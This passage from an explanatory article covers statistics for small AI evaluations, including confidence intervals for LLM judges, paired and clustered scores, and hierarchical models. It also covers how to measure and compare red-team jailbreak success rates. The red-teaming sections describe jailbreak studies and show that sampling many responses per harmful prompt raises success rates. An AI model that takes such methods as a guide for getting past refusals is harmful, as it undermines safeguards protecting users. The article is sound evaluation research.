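| Beta, uniform prior | 73.7% to 93.0% | 60.4% to 84.1% |

The Wilson and Beta intervals are almost identical here, although Wilson's come from inverting a test and the Beta intervals come from a prior. The normal intervals are about as wide as Wilson's, but their endpoints are two or three points higher for A and one or two points higher for B.

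### What the simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random from the uniform distribution. For each accuracy they generated 200 artificial evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and repeated the experiment five times with different random numbers. The standard error of their coverage figures was about 0.1 percentage points or less.

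Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was lower still in smaller evaluations. The bootstrap also fell well short of its stated coverage, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every evaluation size, and they were narrower than normal or bootstrap intervals with the same actual coverage.

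The paper calls the result "a fairly catastrophic failure". That description is accurate for ten questions but too strong for a hundred, where the method behaves like a correct interval with a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96. Good coverage doesn't make a tiny evaluation informative. For example, Wilson's interval runs from 21% to 94% for a model that gets two out of three questions right.

### Intervals for a difference

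Robert Newcombe, a medical statistician, showed in 1998 how to build an interval for the gap between two independent scores from their Wilson intervals. Write *l* and *u* for the lower and upper Wilson limits of each judge. The gap A − B would be smaller than it looks if A's true accuracy were near its lower limit and B's near its upper limit. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once, so Newcombe combines the two distances as one combines independent standard errors:

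lower limit = (*p̂*_A − *p̂*_B) − √( (*p̂*_A − *l*_A)² + (*u*_B − *p̂*_B)² )

upper limit = (*p̂*_A − *p̂*_B) + √( (*u*_A − *p̂*_A)² + (*p̂*_B − *l*_B)² ).

For the two judges, the lower limit is 12 − √(12.2² + 10.1²) = −3.8 points and the upper limit is 12 + √(7.0² + 13.6²) = +27.3 points. Bowyer and colleagues agree that Newcombe's interval is better than the normal one but object that it is harder to implement and missing from standard software. The objection seems weak because the formula needs only two Wilson intervals and a square root.

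Their own method is to draw a few thousand accuracies from each judge's Beta distribution and subtract them in pairs. The middle 95% of the differences for A and B runs from about −4 to +27 points. The same draws show how often A's accuracy exceeds B's, which is about 93% of the time. (The draws also give an interval for the odds ratio, another way to express the gap.)

Both calculations ignore that the judges graded the same responses. A paired version of Newcombe's formula subtracts a term for the correlation under each square root, as Miller does for standard errors. With the observed correlation of 0.29, it gives −1.4 to +25.4, compared with −1.3 to +25.3 for the paired normal interval. At 50 responses and 12 disagreements, pairing affects the interval more than the choice between Newcombe's formula and the central limit theorem.

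The choice of interval matters when disagreements are scarcer. Suppose A were right on four responses that B got wrong, and B were never right where A was wrong. The paired normal interval would run from +0.4 to +15.6 points and exclude zero. Yet if the judges were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same judge one time in eight. The Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary response to each type of disagreement before applying the normal formula, would run from −1.3 to +16.7 points and so include zero.

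Bowyer and colleagues handle pairing with a Bayesian model that gives each question two hidden scores, one per AI model. The two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, and an AI model answers correctly if its hidden score is above zero. Each AI model's average hidden score determines its accuracy, and ρ determines how often both succeed on the same questions. The prior is uniform for both accuracies and favours positive values of ρ.

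No simple formula gives the resulting distribution, so the analyst approximates it by importance sampling:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of the two accuracies and ρ from the prior.
2. Calculate from each combination the probabilities of the four cells of the paired table (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong).
3. Weight each combination by how probable it makes the observed table.
4. Resample the combinations in proportion to their weights and take the middle 95% of the accuracy differences.

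In their simulations of paired evaluations with small samples, the normal and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below the stated level, but the Bayesian interval did not.

### Clusters and scores that are not averages

Miller's clustered standard error needs many clusters. With only one cluster, the deviations from the average cancel and the formula gives a standard error of almost zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval had correct coverage in small samples. Wilson's interval doesn't account for clustering, because it assumes that every answer is independent.

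Their alternative is a two-level Bayesian model. The model under evaluation has an overall accuracy θ, and its accuracy on each cluster comes from a Beta distribution with parameters *d*θ and *d*(1 − θ), whose average is θ. A large *d* means the model does about equally well on every cluster. The analyst puts a uniform prior on θ and a Gamma(1, 1) prior on *d*, then applies importance sampling to the number of correct answers in each cluster. This was the only method in the comparison that had the right coverage at every sample size.

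The test was harsher than many real benchmarks. In this model, two answers from the same cluster have a correlation of 1/(1 + *d*), which exceeds 0.5 in 63% of draws from the prior. MGSM, the multilingual mathematics benchmark, has a correlation of about 0.28, and only 8% of draws are that low. A clustered standard error should do better on a benchmark like MGSM, which has a lower correlation and 250 clusters.

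The Bayesian approach also works for scores that are not averages. The F₁ score, which evaluators use when one kind of output is rare, equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful outputs that a judge correctly flags, FP the number of harmless ones it wrongly flags, and FN the number of harmful ones it misses. Suppose a judge correctly flags 8 of 50 outputs, wrongly flags 2, misses 4 and correctly passes 36. Its F₁ score is 16/22, or 73%. The delta method, which extends the central limit theorem to such formulas by approximating them with a straight line near the estimate, gives an interval of 52% to 94%. The Bayesian interval, with a uniform prior over the four outcomes, is 46% to 86%. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian interval's coverage was close to the stated level and the bootstrap interval's coverage was below it.

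### A test the Bayesian method could not fail

The main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals because the true accuracies were drawn from a uniform distribution and the results were then analysed with a uniform prior. Given any set of answers, a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated probability. When the true accuracies come from the prior, the interval must therefore contain the true accuracy 95% of the time on average, whatever the number of questions. The same argument covers the paired and clustered experiments, which also generated data from the model used in the analysis. The good average coverage in those experiments follows from the design (apart from errors in the numerical approximation) and is not evidence that the method works on real benchmarks.

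The results for Wilson's interval are real evidence because the method uses no prior. The failures of the normal interval and the bootstrap are also real evidence.

Bowyer and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the experiments with accuracies drawn from three other distributions, concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83% respectively, while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. For single scores, the mismatch made the credible intervals too wide, but the effect shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. In the clustered experiments, coverage stayed close to ideal. Bowyer and colleagues conclude that Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal methods and often better. Matching the normal methods is a low standard, but intervals that are too wide are safer than intervals that are too narrow.

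They also fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and generated 3,000 datasets for each setting, with much the same results. However, intervals based on a uniform prior can fail badly when the true accuracy is closer to 0% or 100%. If a model with a true accuracy of 98% gets nine out of ten questions right, the credible interval stops at 97.7% and excludes the true value. The interval includes it only when the model gets all ten right, so its coverage is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Wilson's upper limit after nine right answers is 98.2%, just enough to include the true value, and its coverage is 98%. Under the uniform prior, an accuracy of 98% is no more likely than one of 50%, which is a poor assumption for an easy test.

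For paired comparisons, they fixed the gap between the two models' accuracies at 0, 3 or 8 points. When the accuracies were equal, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage, and the Bayesian advantage appeared as the gap grew. A false claim that one model is better can occur only when the models are equally good, so the experiments give little reason to think that paired normal intervals produce many more such claims. The damage is mainly to estimates of the size of a real gap. The original paired experiment drew the two accuracies independently from a uniform distribution, so they differed by 33 points on average, much more than most pairs of models that people would compare.

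### Independent simulations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a separate set of simulations to choose default methods for evalstats, a software package for small AI evaluations. He fixed the true pass rate at twelve values between 2% and 98% instead of drawing it from a prior. His results for single right-or-wrong scores, averaged over several sample sizes up to 100, were as follows:

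| Method | Average coverage | Worst scenario | Average width | Coverage on real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points | 95.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points | 97.5% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 points | 95.9% |

This supports most of what Bowyer and colleagues concluded about single scores. The normal interval contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. Wilson's interval was reliable throughout, and Clopper-Pearson was safe but wide. The Beta interval did well on average, but its worst scenario was about as bad as the ten-question example above. Wilson's interval seems the better default for a single score unless the evaluator has a reason to want a Bayesian analysis.

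Seven of the twelve pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the normal interval is weakest. For the last column, Arawjo took small random samples from the results of large benchmarks and treated the full benchmark score as the true value. The normal interval covered that value 85% of the time with 15 items, 93% with 50 and 95% with 100. So on ordinary benchmarks, the normal interval may need closer to 100 items than "a few hundred" to be reliable, at least for a single score from independent questions.

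Coverage also depends on the type of score. For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, Arawjo found that an ordinary interval with Student's *t* multiplier contained the true value 94.7% of the time. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, which can pile up at either end, it did so 91.4% of the time. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale, which has no ends, and converting the limits back raised coverage to 95.1%.

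The bootstrap also did badly on paired right-or-wrong scores, where its intervals covered the true difference 78% of the time overall and 89% with 100 items. But when the two parties were equally good, its intervals excluded zero in only 2.3% of cases, less than the nominal 5%. This is probably because a sample without any disagreements produces an interval from zero to zero, which is correct only if there is no gap, however small.

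Intervals from a variant called the Bayesian bootstrap excluded zero in 28% of the cases where no difference existed. This method gives every item a random positive weight, so if only one item is discordant, every weighted difference has the same sign and the interval excludes zero. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. He makes a partial exception for a version that adds random noise to each resample, but its intervals tend to be too wide.

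The two papers part ways over the best paired interval. Arawjo prefers Bonett and Price's:

| Paired method | Average coverage | Worst scenario | False differences | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 1.6% | 22.9% |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Bayesian, unpaired | 99.0% | 90.7% | 0.7% | 14.6% |

Arawjo says that Bonett and Price's interval beats the paired Bayesian method on worst-case coverage and false positives. But he simulated each paired scenario only 300 times, so a coverage figure near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a gap of 2.7 points between two worst cases is weak evidence. Both methods keep false positives well below 5%, and the Bayesian one detects more real differences. Arawjo prefers to err on the conservative side, but an evaluator who worries more about missing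 a real difference could reasonably choose the Bayesian method. The unpaired Bayesian method, which Bowyer and colleagues call a reasonable and easier alternative, is a poor choice for paired data because it loses about 40% of the power.

### Large benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals are fine once a benchmark is large, but argue that nobody can say in advance how large is large enough. They also argue that the alternatives take almost no extra effort and perform no worse, which is clearly true of Wilson's interval. For Miller's fictional model, which scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions, the normal interval is 64.18% to 66.82% and the Wilson interval is 64.17% to 66.81%.

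The claim is doubtful for the paired Bayesian method. Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on at most 100 questions, and Arawjo reports that it deteriorates beyond about 125. The importance sampling is a probable cause. As data accumulate, the plausible values occupy a smaller part of the prior, so fewer of the 10,000 draws land there. More draws or a better sampling method should help, but on a benchmark of 5,000 questions the published code might give a worse interval than Miller's formula.

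### Borrowing strength between small groups

At UK AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, take the two-level idea further. Evaluation data often have many levels, with repeated attempts at each item, items within topics, topics within domains, and several models taking the same tests. Their framework describes all of this in one statistical model. The log-odds of success on an attempt is a sum of terms, for example one for the model, one for the domain and one for the item:

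log( *p*/(1 − *p*) ) = β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + … + β*ₖXₖ*.

The terms for related groups share a common distribution, whose spread the analysis estimates from the data. This produces partial pooling, in which the estimates for small groups also use data from the other groups. Bowyer's Beta model gives a simplified example. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time overall and its accuracy varies between topics with *d* = 8, which gives the overall average the weight of eight extra questions. A topic with two right answers out of two then gets an estimate of (2 + 0.6 × 8)/(2 + 8), or 68%, instead of 100%. A topic with 30 right out of 40 moves only from 75% to 72.5%.

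Luettgau and colleagues say that this supports robust conclusions with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, whereas Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. The two positions are compatible if the small evaluation belongs to a larger family, because the other evaluations supply the missing information. A single evaluation of ten questions has no related evaluations to draw on, so its result will depend heavily on the prior.

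Pooling also assumes that the groups are similar. If a model is unusually weak in one domain and few questions test that domain, partial pooling will pull its score there towards the average and may hide the weakness.

Another argument for the framework concerns safety thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that a model becomes worrying once it solves more than 25% of the tasks on a test, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. On a test with 50 tasks, 12 successes is 24% and 13 is 26%. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the true success rate exceeds 25% is 48% with 12 successes and 61% with 13. A decision-maker can act on those probabilities instead of treating one task as the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one.

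Their rule for comparing models is less convincing. They infer a difference if two credible intervals do not overlap, and equivalence if the intervals overlap fully. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for repeated answers to the same questions, also declares a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, this requires a gap of more than 3.92 standard errors, whereas the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.77. The equivalence rule is riskier, because two small evaluations can have wide, almost identical intervals while the models differ considerably. To claim equivalence, the evaluator has to decide which gaps are too small to matter and check that the whole interval for the difference lies inside that range.

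Evidence that hierarchical models do better in practice is still limited. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with naive intervals and two kinds of bootstrap on question-and-answer benchmarks and one benchmark of AI agents. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimate of how much reasoning effort affects performance was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. But a model that pulls estimates towards a common value will be more stable even if that value is wrong. Hierarchical models also take more work, since the analyst has to choose priors and check that the sampling algorithm has converged.

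Unlike Wilson's interval, they can allow for variation beyond that of independent trials. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially when AI agents carry out long tasks. A model with an extra parameter for this variation fitted the results much better on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. On such tests, even an interval with perfect coverage in simulations of independent answers will be too narrow.

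## The view that the target must be defined before red teams are compared

Even an interval with perfect coverage only shows how far a score might be from the quantity it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that red teams often leave that quantity undefined. They imagine a team whose new jailbreak (a method for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) has an attack success rate of 65%, against 40% for an older one. The new method succeeded more often in that test, but to call it better, the team also has to generalise beyond the test and show that the rate is a sensible measure of "better".

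They draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would call a new treatment superior because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. No sample, however large, would make that claim valid. They found that such comparisons are common in red teaming.

### What an attack success rate estimates

In their framework, three choices fix the estimand:

- **Success criteria:** which responses count as undesirable.
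- **Goals:** the distribution of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent.
- **Conditions:** the attackers' access, information and resources.

Analysts also have to decide how to combine several attempts into one verdict on each goal. In practice, they rely on an imperfect judge to apply the success criteria and a list of prompts to represent the goals.

Two rates support a comparison if they meet the requirements of conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare their estimands. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand.

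Red teams often leave even the success criteria undefined. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to make AI assistants misbehave and deliberately did not define "harmful". When three reviewers later rated a sample of the same conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original attackers was only 0.49 on a yes-or-no question, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If people disagree that much about what counts as a success, two teams can report different rates for the same behaviour.

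### One response or 392

The clearest mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues describe comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, with an established one called GCG. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, they reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG. But their method collected 392 responses to each harmful prompt and in effect succeeded if any of them was harmful. GCG got a single response. (In the original procedure, a separate classifier picked which of the 392 responses to submit to the judge, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the rate only modestly.)

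Suppose that each response has a 1% chance of being harmful and that responses are independent. The chance that all 392 are harmless is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so the method succeeds 98% of the time. In general, if *p* is the chance that one response achieves a goal, the chance that at least one of *K* responses does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*:

| Chance per response | 1 response | 50 responses | 392 responses |
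|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | almost 100% |

A significance test can't detect the problem. If each of the two published rates came from 100 goals, the unpaired 95% interval for the gap would run from 47 to 69 points. Chance doesn't explain a gap that large, but the difference in the number of attempts might. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts at each goal.

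The formula can't convert one kind of rate into the other, because *p* differs between goals. The one-response rate is the average of *p* over the goals, while the best-of-*K* rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Suppose one system always complies with 30% of harmful requests and never with the rest. Its rate is 30% with either one response or fifty. Another system has a 1% chance of complying with each request, so its rate is 1% with one response and 39% with fifty. The second system is much safer against people who ask once but less safe against people who ask fifty times. Both rates are legitimate, and the choice depends on which attackers the evaluator is worried about.

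Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated part of the experiment, drawing 49 responses per prompt at each of many sampling settings. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-response rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the best-of-49 rate varied widely. At some settings, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which becomes large over 49 attempts. Huang and colleagues had concluded that certain settings make models more vulnerable. The new results suggest that much of the increase came from counting the best of many attempts, although the one-response rate rose more clearly on the 7-billion-parameter model.

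The design of an exercise can also give testers repeated attempts. Anthropic's crowdworkers saw two responses on every turn and chose the more harmful one, which Ganguli and colleagues say gave them twice as many opportunities to catch harmful behaviour. The crowdworkers' results aren't directly comparable with those of testers who see only one response.

Published names don't help much in telling these rates apart. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" sometimes means the share of goals that at least one attack achieves and sometimes the success rate of the single best attack. Suppose a team tries ten attacks on 50 goals and each attack achieves five of them. The best attack has a success rate of 10%, but the share of goals that at least one attack achieves could be anything from 10%, if all ten achieve the same five goals, to 100%, if they all achieve different ones.

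Choosing the best attack and reporting its success rate on the same goals also biases that rate upward. If twenty attacks each had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best would score about 63% on 50 goals by luck alone. Testing the chosen attack on new goals removes this bias.

### A baseline of asking again

If repeated attempts alone raise the success rate, a new jailbreak should do better than simply repeating the unmodified prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 harmful prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. That study used about fifty attempts per goal for each jailbreak but only one for the unmodified prompts. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 0.88, compared with 0.31 for the unmodified prompts.

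Chouldechova and colleagues submitted the same unmodified prompts fifty times each, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one harmful response. Most of the lead over the baseline therefore seems to have come from the number of attempts. They warn that the 83% and 88% figures are not directly comparable because their experiment used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses.

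Even with identical judges, the remaining gap of five points would be inconclusive, because the unpaired interval for 160 goals runs from about −3 to +13 points. The jailbreak may still be useful, since an advantage of ten points would also fit the data. Many of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on this model, well under the repetition baseline.

### Prompts that are not harmful

A rate can measure its estimand badly even when the estimand is well defined. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, based on the policies of five large AI companies. Unmodified prompts succeeded at rates of 0.8 to 0.94 in categories such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were not requests for anything forbidden. One was a question about how the paid subscription model of adult websites works.

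They then checked all ten prompts in the political activities category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign materials, without giving it enough detail to do so. Llama 3 refused the one prompt where complying would be a clear violation. If a judge counted every answer as a success, a system that refused only that prompt would have an attack success rate of 90% without ever clearly breaking the policy.

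Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks succeed most often in this category despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition, with success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The content check seriously weakens that conclusion, but it is one group's reading of one company's policy. Some of the seven borderline cases depend on how broadly one reads the word "facilitate", and others on whether campaign material breaks the rule if it isn't aimed at a particular demographic group.

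Comparisons between categories are also hard to interpret because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts. A system may fail more often on hate speech than on crime only because the hate-speech prompts were more cleverly written. If both sets of prompts were random samples of what users ask, the comparison would show how often the system fails in each category in real use, but not whether it is inherently weaker in one of them.

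Judges can undermine validity too, if they make more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's.

### The instructions are part of the test

The conditions include the attackers' instructions, which vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. The study then gave a single attacker, a language model, 45 versions of instructions based on five real exercises, and the attacker produced 22,500 attacks on five target models.

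For some models, the attack success rate depended heavily on how precisely the instructions specified the harm. Against a model called GLM-5.2, the rate was 13.9% when the instructions specified physical harm in general and 5.1% when they specified a narrower type of physical harm. An evaluator who gave one team the broad version and another the narrow one could mistake the resulting gap for a difference in skill.

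Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. This result is weaker because Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove the examples. Only some of the five original exercises had them, so any other difference between the exercises could explain the gap.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that exercises with different instructions are not comparable and that a rate reported without its instructions is "uninterpretable". This is too sweeping if it rules out every comparison, because an evaluator may want to compare whole packages of testers, tools and instructions. But the evaluator can't then attribute the result to the testers. To compare testers, the evaluator should give them the same instructions.

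### What counts as a trial

Once the estimand is clear, the analyst still needs to count the independent observations. With a fixed list of prompts, each prompt is usually one trial. For adaptive red teams, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that the whole campaign is one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the responses to the previous ones, has run one trial. The probes are not independent and don't have the same chance of success, because the later ones use what the expert has learned.

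To run a second trial, the team must start again with a different operator or, for an automated attacker, a different random seed. The new campaign can't use anything from the old one. If a red team runs five campaigns of up to 100 probes each and three achieve their goal, the success rate is 60%, and Wilson's interval runs from 23% to 88%. An analyst who used 500 probes as the sample size, instead of five campaigns, would get about 56% to 64%. The budget of 100 probes is part of the estimand, since campaigns of 1,000 probes would presumably succeed more often.

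The same confusion can arise with fixed prompts if each one gets several responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. This gives a rate per prompt of 1.2%, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate per response matters because users receive individual responses. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card doesn't contain enough information to narrow that range.

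### Comparing two teams

Two hypothetical red teams have five testers each. Every tester makes ten separate attempts on the same system, with the same goals, instructions and success criteria. Team A's testers succeed 9, 8, 3, 2 and 3 times, and Team B's succeed 4, 3, 3, 1 and 4 times. Team A therefore succeeds in 25 of 50 attempts and Team B in 15 of 50, a gap of 20 percentage points.

If all 100 attempts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 9.6 points and the 95% interval would run from +1 to +39. But two members of Team A account for most of its successes. The analyst should treat each tester as a cluster, calculate each tester's success rate, and use the variance of those rates:

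SE = √( *v*_A/*m*_A + *v*_B/*m*_B ),

where *v* is the variance between a team's testers and *m* is their number. Team A's rates of 90%, 80%, 30%, 20% and 30% have a variance of 0.105, and Team B's have a variance of 0.015. The standard error is √(0.105/5 + 0.015/5), or 15.5 points. With so few testers and such unequal variances, the multiplier from Student's *t* distribution is about 2.55, and the interval runs from about −20 to +60.

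The wider interval is right if the claim is about how the teams recruit, train or equip their testers, because other recruits might have done better or worse. Even unlimited attempts by the same testers would reduce the standard error of Team A's rate only from 14.5 points to about 13, so the evaluator needs more testers. The calculation is the same for automated red teams, with campaigns in place of testers.

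An evaluator who wants to know which of two *systems* is easier to attack can have each tester try both. Suppose Team A's five testers succeed 9, 8, 3, 2 and 3 times on one system and 6, 6, 1, 1 and 1 times on another. The totals are again 25 and 15, but the analyst can now compare each tester's two results, which differ by 30, 20, 20, 10 and 20 points. The standard error of the mean difference is 3.2 points, and the interval runs from +11 to +29. Differences in skill no longer matter much, because every tester was more successful against the first system. The evaluator should randomise the order in which testers see the systems, since they may improve with practice. With only five testers, the interval also depends on the differences being roughly normally distributed.

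If each tester can attack only one system, the evaluator should assign testers to systems at random. If in-house experts attack a company's new model and crowdworkers attacked the old one, the company can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the testers. Randomly assigned groups may still differ in skill, but only by chance, and a confidence interval based on the variation between testers accounts for that.

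Anthropic assigned its 324 crowdworkers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. Hiding the model matters because testers might give up sooner on a model they believe is safe. Ganguli and colleagues found that some testers were much more effective than others and that about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Some used templates to write many near-copies of one attack. If all of a tester's attacks gave the same result, the full set of attacks would provide about as much information as 77 equally active testers would.

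Ganguli and colleagues checked their results with a mixed model. Like the hierarchical models of Luettgau and colleagues, it includes a term for each group, in this case each tester, so it doesn't treat attacks by a few prolific testers as if they came from thousands of independent ones. The main findings held, including that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

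### One model with two scores

Benchmark scores depend on conditions too. In September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize published two results on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The model's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results at each level of reasoning effort:

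| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores come from different effort levels, so the like-for-like comparison is at maximum effort, 62.7% against 98.6%. More effort helped considerably in the Standard harness, at least above the low setting, but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter.

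Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one, and TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistaken comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points, not 92.

TNW's headline goes too far the other way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. Three times 7.8% is about 23%, so the harness alone is unlikely to explain Astra's result.

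ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. A customer who will use those features may reasonably care more about the second result. Using the same harness for every model doesn't settle which conditions are fair. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that identical procedures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, and a benchmark is invalid for a model that saw its questions in training, even if every model gets the same questions.

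### Where a mismatch matters less

Many red teams don't need a rate. If a company wants to know whether its system can be made to reveal private data, one reproducible example is enough, and nobody has to define a distribution of goals first. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to exercises whose results people might compare. An example proves that a failure exists but doesn't show which of two systems fails more often.

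They also call comparable estimands a necessary condition for a meaningful comparison. That seems slightly too strict, because rates with different estimands can occasionally support a conclusion. Extra attempts can't make an attack less likely to achieve a goal. If GCG had scored 0.89 with one response and Generation Exploitation 0.31 with 392, then, apart from sampling and judging errors, GCG would have been the stronger method at 392 responses too. The published comparison was uninformative because the method with more attempts also had the higher rate.

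Matching the estimands doesn't remove chance error. Kaur accepts the criticism of attack success rates but rejects the conclusion some draw from it, that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur calculates what differences these benchmarks can detect if the prompts are independent. Suppose one system gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, with identical goals, conditions and success criteria. An unpaired two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per system to detect the difference with 80% power. HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, have 400 and 520.

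Pairing the results by prompt would reduce the number of prompts needed, but not by enough. Even if the safer system never failed where the other succeeded, the comparison would need about 1,570 prompts, according to the formula for paired yes-or-no scores.

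## Accuracy difference or odds ratio

If one system gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, the rates differ by half a percentage point, but the first is twice the second. Whether an analyst reports the difference or a ratio affects how large the gap looks, how its confidence interval is calculated, and sometimes whether the estimate is finite.

### Three measures of one gap

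Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the success rates of two parties. The difference is *p*_A − *p*_B, and the ratio of rates is *p*_A/*p*_B. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of successes for every failure. The odds ratio divides one party's odds by the other's:

OR = [ *p*_A/(1 − *p*_A) ] / [ *p*_B/(1 − *p*_B) ].

A model that is right 50% of the time has odds of 1, and one that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5. An improvement from 98% to 98.7% has almost the same odds ratio, because the odds rise from 49 to about 76.

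| Change | Difference | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of failure rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 points | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 98% to 98.7% | 0.7 points | 1.01 | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| 74% to 86% (judges B and A) | 12 points | 1.16 | 0.54 | 2.16 |

The ratio of rates depends on whether the analyst counts right or wrong answers. Moving from 98% to 98.7% accuracy increases right answers by less than 1% but reduces wrong ones by 35%. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem, because it is 1.55 for right answers and 1/1.55 for wrong ones.

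People often read an odds ratio as a ratio of rates, which is approximately right when the outcome is rare. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio of rates is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.01. The two can differ widely when the outcome is common, as correct answers are for Judges A and B. A's odds of being right are 2.16 times B's, but A is right only 1.16 times as often. *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models* (2025) attributes the popularity of odds ratios mainly to logistic regression and warns that their interpretation is often misleading.

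### The case for each

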